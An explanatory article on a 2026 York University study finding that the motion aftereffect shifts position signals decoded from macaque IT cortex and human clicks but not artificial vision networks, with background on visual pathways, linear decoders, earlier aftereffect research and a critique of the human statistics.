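# The motion aftereffect in primate brains and AI vision networks: the York University study of October 2026

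## What did the study find, and what does one need to know to follow it?

The motion aftereffect is a visual illusion in which still things seem to move, or to be shifted, in the opposite direction to motion that someone has been watching for a while. In 2026 a group at York University in Toronto, led by the neuroscientist Kohitij Kar, reported that a signal for object position in the brains of macaque monkeys shifts in the same direction as people's judgements. The artificial vision networks the group tested still gave positions very close to the true one.

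In a trial, a human participant looks at a white cross while stripes drift rightward across the screen for three seconds (and for thirty seconds before the first trial). A grey picture of a bear against a natural background then appears for a tenth of a second, the screen goes blank, and the participant clicks where the bear was. On average, the click lands slightly to the left of where people click when they have seen no stripes. If the stripes drift leftward, it lands slightly to the right, even though the picture is the same. The study uses 40 pictures of eight kinds of object (bears, elephants, faces, cars, dogs, apples, chairs and planes). Vision scientists call the stripes a grating and, when used this way, the adapter.

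The monkeys saw almost the same sequence, with a 300-millisecond blank between the stripes and the picture, while electrodes recorded from their inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. The networks received the same pictures, and those that accept video also received the drifting stripes.

Elizaveta Yakubovskaya, Hamidreza Ramezanpour, Matteo Dunnhofer and Kar posted the preprint *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object...* on 11 March 2026. It describes all three sets of experiments. *Current Biology* published the study on 2 October 2026. An early version, presented as a conference poster in May 2024, had a different result for one network. *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models*, by Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, reported that a video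 network named SlowFast showed a bias similar to the monkeys'. The 2026 preprint reports almost none in SlowFast. This change is a reason to look closely at how the group tested the networks.

### Degrees of visual angle

Vision researchers measure positions and sizes as angles at the eye, because a one-centimetre shift on a screen looks smaller from farther away. An object of width S at distance D takes up an angle of 2 × arctan(S / 2D). One centimetre seen from one metre and two centimetres seen from two metres both take up about 0.57 degrees, so they cast images of the same size on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The full Moon is about half a degree across, and a thumb at arm's length is about two degrees wide.

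Yakubovskaya and colleagues convert pixels to degrees with a short formula. For a point p pixels from the left edge of a picture s pixels wide, the horizontal position is

d = (p − s/2) × 16/s

Zero is the middle of the picture, positive numbers are to the right, and one degree is a sixteenth of the picture's width. Across the 40 pictures, the leftmost object is at pixel 76 of 256, which is 3.25 degrees left of centre, and the rightmost is at pixel 184, which is 3.5 degrees right of centre.

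The preprint describes the pictures as covering "8° of foveal eccentricity", which fits the formula only if the eight degrees run from the centre to the edge. The human participants also did the task online, and the preprint gives no viewing distance for them. The closer they were to the screen, the larger the picture was on the retina. For the human results, it is safest to read "one degree" as "a sixteenth of the picture's width" and treat the angle at the eye as approximate.

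### Maps and pathways in the brain

Signals from the retina first reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex, an area at the back of the head. This area is retinotopic, meaning that neighbouring patches of retina drive neighbouring patches of cortex, forming a somewhat distorted map of the retina. An object's location is therefore implicit in which neurons are active. If its image moves on the retina, a different group of neurons responds.

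Beyond this first stage, the primate visual system splits into two pathways. The ventral pathway runs forward along the lower part of the brain into the temporal lobes, and the dorsal pathway runs upward into the parietal lobes. *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?* (Freud, Behrmann and Snow, 2020) reviews how researchers have understood these pathways. In the early 1980s, Mortimer Mishkin and Leslie Ungerleider proposed that the ventral pathway deals with what an object is (its shape, colour and texture) and the dorsal pathway with where it is. According to *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*, part of the evidence came from the late 19th century, when researchers found that primates with parietal damage had trouble locating objects, while those with temporal damage had trouble telling them apart. About ten years after Mishkin and Ungerleider's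 proposal, Melvyn Goodale and David Milner distinguished the pathways by purpose instead, with ventral vision for perceiving and dorsal vision for guiding action.

Three areas matter for the York study. V4 is a middle stage of the ventral pathway and passes signals on to IT cortex, where the group made its recordings. The middle temporal area, MT, specialises in motion and belongs to the dorsal pathway; in macaques, as *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information in the Primate Medial Temporal Lobe* lays out the anatomy, it leads on to the posterior parietal cortex. (The names are unhelpful. MT and IT both have "temporal" in them and sit on different pathways.)

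In the textbook scheme, the dorsal pathway handles both location and motion, so an illusion in which motion changes apparent location should not affect IT cortex. That is much of what makes the finding interesting, but it is less surprising than the scheme suggests because the division between the pathways was never that strict. Freud and colleagues collect evidence that the dorsal pathway contributes to perceiving depth, orientation and shape. Some patients with ventral damage, who have lost much of their ability to recognise objects, can still work out an object's three-dimensional structure. Ventral areas also contain neurons that prefer one direction of motion, as *Specialized contributions of mid-tier stages of dorsal and ventral pathways to stereoscopic processing in macaque* points out, and V4 receives strong connections from MT. In 2016, Ha Hong, Daniel Yamins and colleagues had shown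 that one can read an object's position from the activity of IT neurons, but nobody knew what kind of position that was.

### What an artificial vision network is

An artificial vision network turns the pixel values of a picture into an output, such as the label "bear", through a long chain of simple calculations. Its basic element is a unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer is a set of units at the same stage of the chain, which typically take their inputs from the layer before. Training adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples until the outputs are right.

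A feature is, roughly, a pattern that a unit responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle or, in later layers, something more like an ear. Researchers also call the responses themselves features, so "the features of a layer" means all the numbers the layer produces for one picture. In one of the networks in the York study, the layer of interest has 512 features at each location in a 4 by 4 grid, or 8,192 numbers per picture.

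Most of the tested networks are static, meaning they process one image at a time and keep no trace of earlier images. A video network takes a sequence of frames, so earlier frames can in principle affect how it processes the current one.

Neuroscientists compare such networks with IT cortex because, over the past decade, networks built for practical vision tasks have turned out to be the best available models of how the brain recognises objects. In *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), a York University press release about a different study from the same laboratory, Kar explains that people call these systems "brain-like" because they can predict activity in the brain areas involved in object recognition. The match is partial and mostly concerns responses to still pictures. For each network, Yakubovskaya and colleagues treated the layer that best fits recordings from IT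 cortex, according to the Brain-Score benchmark, as the network's counterpart of IT.

### How a decoder gets a position out of neurons

The group estimated the bear's position from the responses of many neurons in IT cortex, because no single neuron's response is enough to determine it. They used a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of those responses.

Suppose there are only three neurons (the numbers here are invented). Neuron A fires more the further right an object lies, neuron B fires more the further left it lies, and neuron C fires for bears wherever they are. A decoder fitted to many pictures might arrive at this rule:

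estimated position = 0.2 × A − 0.2 × B + 0 × C

One picture of a bear makes neuron A fire 20 times a second, B 15 times and C 40 times. The estimate is 4 − 3 + 0, or one degree to the right of centre. When the same picture appears after stripes moving to the right, the neurons fire 17, 15 and 32 times a second, and the estimate becomes 3.4 − 3 + 0, or 0.4 degrees. The decoded position has moved 0.6 degrees to the left, although the picture has not changed. Neuron C slowed the most, but this did not affect the estimate because C has a weight of zero.

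The real decoder works in the same way with upwards of a hundred recording sites, and the fitting procedure finds the weights. It chooses them to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (true position − estimated position)² + α × Σ (weight)²

The left-hand part penalizes errors, and the right-hand part penalizes large weights, with α setting the strength of the weight penalty. The group needed this penalty because it had more recording sites than pictures, and a decoder with that many weights can fit its training pictures perfectly and still be useless on new ones. As a further safeguard, the group fitted each decoder on 30 of the 40 pictures and tested it on the other 10, rotating the sets until every picture had been used for testing. The group used the same method for the networks, with unit responses in place of firing rates.

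The group fitted the decoder to responses recorded without any adapter, using the true positions as the right answers. They then applied it, without changing its weights, to the responses recorded after the stripes. Because the decoder stayed the same, any shift in its estimate must come from the neurons responding differently to the same picture.

However, a decoder is the experimenters' tool. It can show that IT activity contains position in a simple, readable form, but not whether the rest of the monkey's brain reads position out this way, or from IT at all, as the preprint notes.

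### Why the test needs an illusion

In ordinary viewing, an object's true position and its perceived position are nearly the same. A bear one degree right of centre looks one degree right of centre. If a decoder recovers "one degree right" from activity in IT cortex, that activity could reflect either the object's location on the retina, passed on from retinotopic maps earlier in the pathway, or the position the animal perceives. More recordings of the same kind or a better decoder would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same decoded position for every picture.

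The motion aftereffect changes where people see the bear without changing the picture or, as long as the eyes hold still, the light on the retina. The position decoded from IT cortex should therefore stay the same if IT carries inherited retinal location, and shift in the direction people report if it carries perceived position.

Subtracting the estimated position after the rightward adapter from the estimated position after the leftward adapter gives a single measure of the shift. The difference is positive when the shift runs in the direction people report, and zero for a network whose estimate stays at the true position. In the invented example, the rightward stripes brought the estimate down to 0.4 degrees; if leftward stripes pushed it up to 1.6, the difference would be plus 1.2. Three seconds of any moving pattern might make neurons sluggish or an observer less attentive, but the subtraction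 cancels any effect that both adapters produce equally.

The results were positive for both people and IT cortex, and near zero for the networks. The static networks were almost bound to give this result, because they receive the same pixels with or without the stripes and so return the same numbers. Yakubovskaya and colleagues acknowledge that this is a matter of design. The results are more informative for the networks that take video, and for static networks in which the group imitated the way neurons tire.

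### Two likely misreadings

The stripes shift people's answers away from where the object is but leave the networks' answers almost unchanged, so on this point the networks are more accurate. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) presents this as a failure, which could lead readers to think that the networks got something wrong. Its summary is accurate in saying that the networks "failed to reproduce" the shift, but the shift is an error. Calling this a failure makes sense only if the aim is to model human vision or to build a system that sees as people do, and whether machines ought to share such errors is open to argument.

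The monkeys did not report seeing the illusion, though the same article could also be misread on this point. It says that the researchers exposed both people and macaques to the stripes "to induce the position-shift illusion". The monkeys' task was to keep their eyes on a small square in the middle of the screen, and they got water for doing so. All the reports of where an object seemed to be come from people, and all the brain recordings come from monkeys. When Yakubovskaya and colleagues write that IT cortex represents position in "perceptually aligned coordinates", they are relying on human perception and inferring from one species to the other. The inference is reasonable, given how alike the two visual systems are, but the study did not test it by having monkeys report where an object seemed to be.

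## Why does a still object look displaced after one has watched motion?

In 1834 Robert Addams looked at the Falls of Foyers in Scotland for a few seconds and then at the rocks beside the water. Turi and Burr (2012), in *Spatiotopic perceptual maps in humans*, quote his report: "I saw the rocky surface as if in motion upwards". People usually call this effect the waterfall illusion.

Addams thought that after following the falling water, the eyes keep making small unconscious pursuit movements, which make the rocks seem to slide. Wade (2017), in *Falling Waters and Rising Rocks*, rejects this explanation because an eye movement shifts the whole scene and cannot make only one part seem to move. In 1880 Silvanus Thompson showed that people can see two aftereffects at once, rotating in opposite directions, which no eye movement could produce. Later explanations involved neurons that respond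 to motion.

### A tipped balance

Many neurons in the visual cortex are direction-tuned, meaning each fires most for motion in one direction and much less for the opposite direction. Area MT has a high proportion of these neurons. On the standard account, the brain judges motion by comparing the responses of neurons tuned to opposite directions.

Suppose a still picture makes the rightward neurons and the leftward neurons each respond at 10 (the numbers are invented). The difference is zero, so the picture looks still. After someone watches rightward motion for some time, the rightward neurons are fatigued and respond to the same picture at only 7, while the leftward neurons still respond at 10. The difference is now 7 − 10 = −3, as it would be for slow leftward motion, so the picture seems to drift left. The drift fades as the rightward neurons recover.

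Recordings from monkeys broadly support this. In *Direction-specific adaptation in area MT of the owl monkey*, Petersen, Baker and Allman (1985) found that direction-tuned MT neurons responded less to their preferred motion after the animal had watched that motion, and more after it had watched the opposite. So 7 against 11 may be more accurate than 7 against 10. They measured responses to moving patterns, but the illusion involves still ones. Glasser (2011) found that after motion in their preferred direction, neurons responded less to a stationary pattern than they did without any adapting stimulus, and that this drop accounted for most of the imbalance.

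The 7-against-10 sum gets the direction of the illusion right, but it is a crude picture of what individual neurons do. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can affect its firing, and MT receptive fields are about ten times as wide as those in the primary visual cortex (V1). In *Neuronal Adaptation to Visual Motion in Area MT of the Macaque*, Kohn and Movshon (2003) adapted one small region of an MT neuron's receptive field and found that the neuron stayed just as sensitive to patterns in other regions. If the MT neuron itself had tired, it should have responded less everywhere, so much of MT's adaptation seems to come from V1. *Adaptation changes the direction tuning of macaque MT neurons* (Kohn and Movshon, 2004) reports that MT stays most responsive in the adapted direction, where simple fatigue would predict the largest loss.

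Motion adaptation also affects neurons outside the motion areas. Neurons in V4, which sends signals to IT cortex, generally respond similarly whichever way a pattern moves, but *Neurons in macaque area V4 acquire directional tuning after adaptation to motion* (2005) reports that they become direction-selective after adaptation.

### Displacement without visible drift

So far this explains why the rocks seem to move, but not why a still object seems to be in a different place.

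Snowden (1998), in *Shifts in perceived position following adaptation to visual motion*, made a still pattern appear to drift and found that its perceived position also shifted. Snowden was investigating a different puzzle, raised by Romi Nijhawan, in which a moving object appears ahead of a stationary one flashed right beside it. One explanation was that the brain takes longer to register the flash. A still pattern stays in the same place however long the brain takes to register it, so delays could not explain the shift Snowden found.

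Nishida and Johnston suggested in 1999, as Turi and Burr recount, that the illusory drift shifts the object's apparent position in the same direction. If they were right, the apparent position should not shift without illusory motion.

McGraw, Whitaker and colleagues (2002), in *Motion adaptation distorts perceived visual position*, found that a pattern can look displaced without appearing to move. When the test stripes were at right angles to the adapter's stripes, nobody saw any drift, but the test pattern still looked displaced by a similar amount. Changing the contrast or width of the stripes between adapter and test, which greatly weakens the illusory motion, did not affect the position shift. McGraw and Roach (2008), in *Centrifugal propagation of motion adaptation effects across visual space*, add that the two effects fade at different rates. They also note that when people adapt with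 one eye and view the test with the other, the position shift carries over almost completely, while the illusory motion does not. This matters for the York experiment because a photograph-like picture of a bear has little in common with a set of stripes. An effect that needed the two patterns to match might hardly have changed where the bear appeared to be.

Turi and Burr separated illusory motion from the position shift in another way. Seven observers watched drifting stripes for 60 seconds, with six-second top-ups between trials. In some conditions they then moved their eyes 12 degrees to the right before the test pattern appeared, so that it could fall on the adapted patch of retina or at the adapted place on the screen, but not both. They saw illusory motion only when the pattern fell on the adapted patch of retina, but they saw the position shift in both cases.

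Turi and Burr then cancelled the illusory drift by moving the test pattern at whatever speed made it look still to each observer. The retina-matched position shift disappeared, while the screen-matched shift did not change. When the eyes did not move, the shift fell by about half. A still pattern shown for only 50 milliseconds, too briefly to give much sense of drift, produced similar results. They conclude that the position shift has two causes, one working through the illusory drift and one independent of it, which would make Nishida and Johnston's account partly right.

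Turi and Burr also make a larger claim, which they acknowledge is more contentious, that the brain keeps a map of external space which motion can distort. They tested only seven observers and tracked their eyes in separate training sessions. But the cancellation result they found when observers kept their eyes still does not depend on the map. The York participants saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, so visible drift probably contributed little to their errors.

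McGraw and Roach measured these shifts by having observers adapt to two patches of stripes, one drifting up and the other down, and then judge whether two plain blobs were level. For two observers with widely spaced patches, the fitted shift peaked at about 0.27 degrees, half the width of the full Moon, and rose to 0.34 degrees with larger patches. The York group found shifts of the same order in people. More surprisingly, when the adapting patches were close to where people were looking, blobs several degrees outside the patches shifted about as much as blobs in the same place as the patches, whereas tilt aftereffects stayed close to the adapted spot. MT receptive fields near the centre of gaze are too small for a single neuron to cover both the patch and a blob that far away, and McGraw and Roach say that no explanation based on known receptive fields fits easily.

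Causal evidence also comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses through the skull to disrupt the cortex underneath. In *Motion-sensitive neurones in V5/MT modulate perceived spatial position*, Barrett, McGraw and Walsh (2004) applied it immediately after people had adapted to motion. Pulses over MT (also called V5) greatly reduced the position shift, and pulses over V1 had no effect on it. So the shift depends on MT, but MT could either represent the object's position itself or distort a position signal held somewhere else.

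### Present motion and past motion

Motion has the opposite effect while it is still on the screen. If stripes drift rightward inside a stationary window, the window looks displaced to the right. Both effects occurred in an experiment by McGraw and Roach. Their two adapting patches looked misaligned because each appeared displaced in the direction of its motion, so the researchers moved the patches until each observer saw them as level. Once the motion had stopped, the still blobs looked displaced the other way.

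The two can be reconciled if apparent position follows whatever the motion system is currently signalling. Past rightward motion leaves that system with a leftward signal, so apparent position should shift left. *Contribution of low-level motion to position shifts* (2024) offers some support. It used a background of dots that physically stepped one way while people saw motion the other way. Discs flashed against this background looked displaced in the direction people saw. The 2002 result from McGraw and colleagues complicates this a little, because the apparent position shifted although nobody saw any motion. If a leftward signal was responsible, it must have been able to shift an object's apparent position without making anything appear to drift.

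Displacement could be useful for present motion, because signals take time to travel from the eye through the cortex. If that takes a tenth of a second, a ball crossing the visual field at 10 degrees per second has moved another degree by the time the brain registers it. Nijhawan proposed that the visual system shifts the perceived position of moving objects forward to make up for the delay. That explanation does not work for past motion, because the bear in the picture is not moving.

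### Is adaptation useful?

The usual explanation for why adaptation is useful is efficient coding. Stripes that have drifted rightward for thirty seconds carry little new information, and a neuron that responds less to them has more of its limited range of firing rates left for whatever changes next. A related explanation is recalibration. If leftward and rightward motion reach the eye about equally often in the long run, a lasting imbalance between the neurons that respond to each may well be a fault in the neurons, and reducing the stronger set's responses corrects it.

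Either way, the illusion is a side effect of neurons changing their responses while later stages keep interpreting those responses as before. The York group's fixed decoder builds in the same assumption.

*Visual aftereffects and sensory nonlinearities from a single statistical framework* (2015) treats aftereffects of motion, colour and texture alike as results of the visual system adjusting to the statistics of its surroundings. In *Aftereffect of perceived motion trajectories* (Nakayama, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024), people watched many objects travelling along paths with the same tilt, and afterwards a new object's path looked tilted the other way. The group attributes this to a process that may play down what the paths have in common and emphasise how they vary. The aftereffect was just as large when the original tilt was itself an illusion caused by motion, and when the real and perceived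 tilts conflicted, it followed the perceived one. The process therefore seems to work on positions that motion has already distorted.

Kohn and Movshon's 2004 paper is the main challenge to the efficient coding explanation. Theories of why adaptation helps have relied on V1, where a neuron's response usually falls most for patterns that match the adapter. Kohn and Movshon point out that the resulting changes in V1 tuning are the wrong kind to explain the aftereffects people report, and MT does not show the same pattern. Turi and Burr call the functional role of the position shift "far from clear".

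To show that adaptation is useful, one would want to see an animal or a neural population do something better because of it. There is some evidence that it helps recognition. Yakubovskaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptation made it easier to classify things that differed from the adapter. But adaptation could help identify objects even if the displacement is purely a disadvantage.

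### How could motion change apparent position?

One explanation is that receptive fields shift. If motion changes which neurons in a retinotopic map respond to an object, later stages that read the map in the usual way will misplace the object. McGraw and Roach cite a human imaging study in which the map in V1 stayed the same whichever way a pattern of stripes drifted, so any distortion probably arises at a later stage of visual processing.

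Sundberg, Fallah and Reynolds (2006), in *A Motion-Dependent Distortion of Retinotopy in Area V4*, tested people and macaques with an illusion in which a coloured bar seems to jump from place to place across the screen. One bar has a different colour for 8.3 milliseconds, and people see it further along the path than it really is, by an average of 0.22 degrees across eight observers. In macaque V4, the pattern of activity that the odd bar evoked shifted in the same direction, by an average of 0.18 degrees. Fifteen of the first 17 neurons showed this effect, and a further 56 neurons gave a shift of 0.16 degrees.

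That is a close match, but the match broke down when the sequence ended with the odd bar. The shift in people fell to 0.09 degrees and was no longer statistically significant, while the shift in V4 stayed at 0.17. Sundberg and colleagues infer that V4 contributes to the illusion and that areas beyond it produce the final percept. (With a p-value of 0.06, the illusion may have weakened rather than vanished, though V4 did not weaken at all.)

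Their shift is also in the direction of the motion, so it belongs with the effects of present motion. They doubt that adaptation caused it, because adaptation is strongest when the adapting and test stimuli are alike, yet there was no significant shift when all the bars had the same colour.

Sundberg and colleagues explain why the monkeys in that study did not report where they saw the bar. Rewarding a monkey for pointing to the true position gives it a reason to correct for the illusion, and rewarding any roughly correct answer makes its answers sloppy. Even if a monkey learned to report what it saw, months of training might alter its V4 responses. Anyone who wants to check the York result by having the animals report what they see faces the same problems.

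A second explanation is that the motion areas send signals to areas that represent position. McGraw and colleagues proposed in 2002 that a specialised group of neurons, sensitive to the direction of motion but largely insensitive to contrast and pattern, alters the position signal in lower visual areas. The stimulation results over MT fit this proposal well. *Motion-induced position shifts occur after motion integration*, by Mather and Pavan, also fits, because it places the shift caused by present motion after the stage at which MT combines local motion signals. Pulses over V1 made no difference, which is harder to reconcile with a change in lower areas. However, those pulses came straight after the adapter and could have missed a signal that reached V1 only once the test pattern appeared.

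Kwon, Tadin and Knill (2015), in *Unifying account of visual motion and position perception*, offer a third explanation, in which the displacement is a reasonable guess. Their model is a Kalman filter, the standard engineering method for tracking something from noisy measurements. It assumes that an object moves and that its surface pattern can move too, as on a spinning football:

position now = previous position + time step × object's velocity

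measured motion of the pattern = object's velocity + pattern's own velocity + noise

When stripes drift inside a stationary window, the model estimates how much of the drift comes from movement of the object itself. If the object's edges are sharp, the position measurements show that it is still. If the edges are blurred, or the object is far from where the person is looking, its position is uncertain, and the model attributes more of the drift to the object because objects in the natural world usually move.

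A simplified version shows why the error settles at a fixed size. Suppose the tracker believes that the object is moving right at 1 degree per second and updates every tenth of a second. At each step it predicts that the object has moved another 0.1 degrees. The position measurement says it has not moved, and the tracker goes a fraction K of the way back. The estimate stops changing when the two balance, at a displacement of

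0.1 × (1 − K) / K

With good position information, say K = 0.5, the object looks 0.1 degrees out of place. With poor information, K = 0.25, it looks 0.3 degrees out. (The full model also keeps revising the velocity.)

The model predicts, unexpectedly, that larger position shifts will go with slower-looking patterns, because attributing more of the drift to the object leaves less for the pattern. Kwon and colleagues found this in every participant, with correlations above 0.89 in magnitude. They then applied the model, with the same fitted settings, to the "curveball" illusion, in which a disc moves straight down while its pattern moves sideways. The model correctly predicted that people would see something physically impossible. They kept seeing the disc move at a slant after its apparent sideways position had stopped changing, at about 250 milliseconds.

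Kwon and colleagues fitted the model to patterns that were really moving. In the motion aftereffect, if tired neurons supplied a leftward signal instead, the same model would make a still object appear shifted to the left. The model explains position shifts without visible drift less well, because it derives perceived motion and perceived position from the same estimates.

These explanations are compatible. The tracker describes what the brain computes, with little detail about which neurons do it. The brain could carry out that computation through a distorted map in V4 or a signal from MT. Sundberg and colleagues themselves suggest that the brain combines position estimates from several areas, weighting each by its reliability.

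### Where does the brain represent illusory position?

In *Neural basis of perceived position in the frame effect*, Choe, Si and colleagues (2026) used functional MRI and a different illusion to look for perceived position across the whole human brain. In the frame effect, two dots flash in turn, one directly above the other, while a surrounding frame moves left and right in time with them. People see the dots on a slant because they judge the dots' positions relative to the frame. The researchers scanned people while they saw this display. They also showed the dots without the frame, either truly vertical or slanted by the amount each person had reported seeing.

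The comparison is useful because an illusory slant and a matching real slant look alike but differ on the retina. Choe and colleagues could decode the real positions well from activity in early visual cortex, but the patterns for illusory positions there did not match those for real ones. Shared patterns appeared only later in the visual pathway, in the upper occipital lobe and where it meets the parietal lobe. A search across the brain found the strongest overlap in parts of the frontal lobe and at the front tip of the temporal lobe. The participants' tasks did not depend on the dots' positions, so the overlap is unlikely to come from participants preparing an answer.

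This is a conference abstract, and it does not include the number of participants. Functional MRI also averages over very large numbers of neurons, so failing to find a shared pattern in early visual cortex is weaker evidence than finding one elsewhere. Many of the regions with shared patterns lie in or near the dorsal pathway, which the textbook scheme already links to processing location. The results therefore left open whether IT cortex would also follow the position people see.

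## How far did people's judgements of position shift?

On average, people placed the same object about a third of a degree (2% of the picture's width) further right after watching stripes move left than after watching them move right. Earlier experiments had found shifts of about this size with stripes and blobs. Yakubovskaya and colleagues needed to measure the shift with the pictures they showed the monkeys, so that they could compare IT activity with human judgements of the same images.

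### The pictures and the task

The 40 test pictures come from a set of 5,760 that Hong and colleagues used in their 2016 work on IT cortex. Each shows an object, rotated by up to 90 degrees, against a randomly chosen background. The object's longest side takes up 25% to 64% of the picture. A chair might lie on its side in front of a hillside, so the background is little help in guessing where the object is.

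The group recruited 79 people aged 18 to 45 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, each for one condition only. Thirty-five saw no stripes, only the cross for half a second before each picture. Of the rest, 22 did the task after seeing stripes move right and 22 after seeing them move left. If each person saw each picture once, as the preprint's analysis implies, those in the stripe conditions watched stripes for a total of two and a half minutes.

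Showing each picture for 100 milliseconds gives people enough time for this task. In *Feed-forward visual processing suffices for coarse localization...*, people located targets more precisely as the viewing time rose from 20 to 100 milliseconds, but longer viewing did not improve their precision further. At 100 milliseconds, the picture also disappears before most people could move their eyes to the object.

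### The size of the shift

The picture was not the same size on everyone's screen, so the group rescaled positions to a common 256-pixel grid before converting them to degrees. Suppose someone's picture was 512 pixels wide and they clicked 300 pixels from its left edge (an invented example). On the common grid that is pixel 150, and the formula gives

(150 − 128) × 16/256 = 1.4 degrees right of centre

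For each picture, the group averaged the clicks in each condition and subtracted the average click of the people who saw no stripes. The shifts below are means over the 40 pictures. Negative horizontal shifts are to the left, and positive vertical shifts are downward.

| | No stripes | Rightward stripes | Leftward stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 22 | 22 |
| Horizontal shift | – | −0.20° | +0.13° |
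| Standard deviation across pictures | – | 0.32° | 0.26° |
| Vertical shift | – | +0.03° | −0.01° |
| Reliability (horizontal, vertical) | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.98 |

Both horizontal shifts are statistically significant, but neither vertical shift is. The left-minus-right difference is 0.13 − (−0.20) = 0.33 degrees. One degree is 16 pixels on the common grid, so the difference is about 5 pixels out of 256. On a picture 8 centimetres wide, it would be less than 2 millimetres. Even the smallest objects are about 64 pixels long, which is about twelve times the difference.

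People ordinarily make larger errors than that in this kind of task. *Gravitational effects of scene information in object localization* reports median errors of about one degree in each of three experiments. The York shift therefore shows up only in averages, and a participant would have had little chance of noticing it, especially as nobody saw stripes moving both ways. Neuroscience News quotes Yakubovskaya as saying that observers "reported the illusion", but they actually reported a position, by clicking.

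The difference is less certain in degrees than in pixels, because the preprint is ambiguous about how wide the picture was. If the picture was 8 degrees across rather than 16, the difference is still 5 pixels but only 0.17 degrees. This doesn't affect the comparison with the monkeys much, because the group used the same scale for the positions it decoded from IT cortex.

Mouse clicks may also underestimate the illusion. If the pointer looked displaced in the same direction as the remembered bear, the two errors would partly cancel. This cancellation is probably modest, because some of the adaptation would have faded by the time people clicked.

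### How consistent was it?

The preprint's statistical tests compare the mean shift with how much it varies from picture to picture. For rightward stripes, the standard error is 0.32/√40, or about 0.05 degrees, and the mean shift is about four times that (t = −3.91). For leftward stripes, t is 3.10.

The left-minus-right difference varies less across pictures than either shift alone. Its standard deviation is 0.23 degrees, whereas it would be about 0.41 if the two shifts varied independently. This is probably because both shifts use the same baseline. If the 35 people without stripes clicked too far right on one picture, that error would enter both shifts and cancel out in the difference. The same calculation as before gives a t of about 9 for the difference, and if the values follow a bell curve, around 37 of the 40 pictures moved the expected way.

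For the same reason, the difference between 0.20 degrees for rightward stripes and 0.13 for leftward ones doesn't show that rightward stripes work better. If the baseline group had clicked 0.035 degrees further left on average, the two shifts would have been equal.

The reliability figures measure agreement between participants. The researchers split the participants in a condition into random halves, averaged each half's clicks for every picture, and correlated the two sets of averages. Averages from half the participants are noisier than averages from all of them, so the researchers corrected the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r), which turns 0.87 into 0.93, for example. Values this high mean that people agreed closely about which objects were further left or right. This addresses the worry that paid participants in online experiments click anywhere to get through the task.

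However, high reliability is not evidence that the shift itself is reliable, because adding a constant to every position doesn't change a correlation. A group whose clicks were all a full degree too far left would have the same reliability.

### Forty pictures or 44 people?

The main weakness is that the tests treat the pictures as the sample, although the question is about people. A t-test over 40 pictures shows that the result would probably hold for other pictures of this kind seen by the same participants, but not that it would hold for other participants.

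Suppose the stripes affected no one, and one of the 22 people in the rightward group clicked 4.4 degrees too far left on every trial, perhaps because of a display problem. The group's average would move left by 4.4/22 = 0.2 degrees on all 40 pictures, and the test would give a highly significant result. Adding more pictures would make the result more significant.

Each person saw only one condition, so the group could not compare anyone's clicks with their own clicks in another condition. The 0.33 degrees is a difference between two sets of 22 people. If σ is the standard deviation of people's personal sideways bias, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

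σ × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.30 × σ

The preprint does not report σ. If σ were 0.2 degrees, a difference of 0.33 degrees would be very strong evidence of a real effect. If σ were 0.5, the difference would be just over two standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. If σ were 1, it would be just over one standard error, which could easily arise by chance. The preprint also does not report whether the group assigned people to conditions at random.

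People differ in how they misplace things. *Spatial localization during open-loop smooth pursuit* tested eight people who kept their eyes on a fixed point while a flash appeared to one side. One participant saw flashes at 8 degrees as though they were at 5, while others saw them as further out than they were. An error of 3 degrees is much larger than the shift of 0.33 degrees, but errors towards or away from the centre have little effect on the average click in the York study. The York objects lie on both sides of the picture, with an average position only 0.19 degrees left of centre, so errors on the left mostly cancel errors on the right. Even a group that halved every object's distance from the centre would move its average click by only about 0.09 degrees.

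(The York participants do seem to have clicked closer to the centre than they should have. Working backwards from the correlations and standard deviations in the preprint, their average clicks had a horizontal spread of roughly 0.8 degrees from picture to picture, against 1.3 for the objects.)

A constant bias to one side would be more serious, because it would not cancel.

### What the opposite shifts and the vertical axis rule out

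The two groups that watched moving stripes had longer, more tiring trials than the baseline group. A control group watching stationary stripes would have helped to separate the effects of trial length and fatigue from the effect of motion. But trial length and fatigue should affect both stripe groups about equally, so they cancel in the left-minus-right difference. A habit that most mouse users share, such as clicking slightly too far left, also cancels. Participants who guessed at the purpose of the experiment would perhaps be more likely to click in the direction of the stripes, which is the wrong direction to explain the results.

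The vertical results show that the effect is confined to the axis of the motion. They also give a rough idea of how much two groups of 22 differ by chance. The leftward and rightward groups differed vertically by only 0.04 degrees, about an eighth of the horizontal difference. If people's constant vertical biases had a standard deviation of one degree, two groups would agree that closely only about one time in ten, so these biases probably varied less than that. This is reassuring, but it is a single comparison, and people's biases could vary more horizontally than vertically.

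Eye movements are harder to rule out. People tend to follow drifting stripes with their eyes. The cross was meant to prevent this, but the group did not track the online participants' gaze. If someone's eyes had drifted a little to the right with the stripes, the bear would have been further left than usual relative to the centre of their gaze. If their brain did not fully allow for the drift, they might have clicked too far left. This error would reverse with the direction of the stripes and leave vertical judgements unchanged, just as the illusion does, so neither check rules it out. Eye movements are less of a concern for the monkeys, because the group tracked their eyes and discarded trials in which their gaze wandered too far.

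A less important limitation is that the study did not control people's screens, so the speed and spacing of the stripes at the eye varied from person to person (the preprint gives no values for either). That probably added noise, but it does not explain why the two groups' judgements shifted in opposite directions.

The researchers could settle part of this with the data they already have. They could average each person's clicks over the 40 pictures and compare the 22 averages in one group with the 22 in the other, or fit a model that allows for variation among both people and pictures. A new experiment could test each person with both directions, on separate days, with an eye tracker. It could also use stripes that drift up and down, which should make the shift vertical. The 2024 poster by Yakubovskaya and colleagues describes monkeys watching stripes that moved in four directions, so the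 laboratory has already used a similar design.

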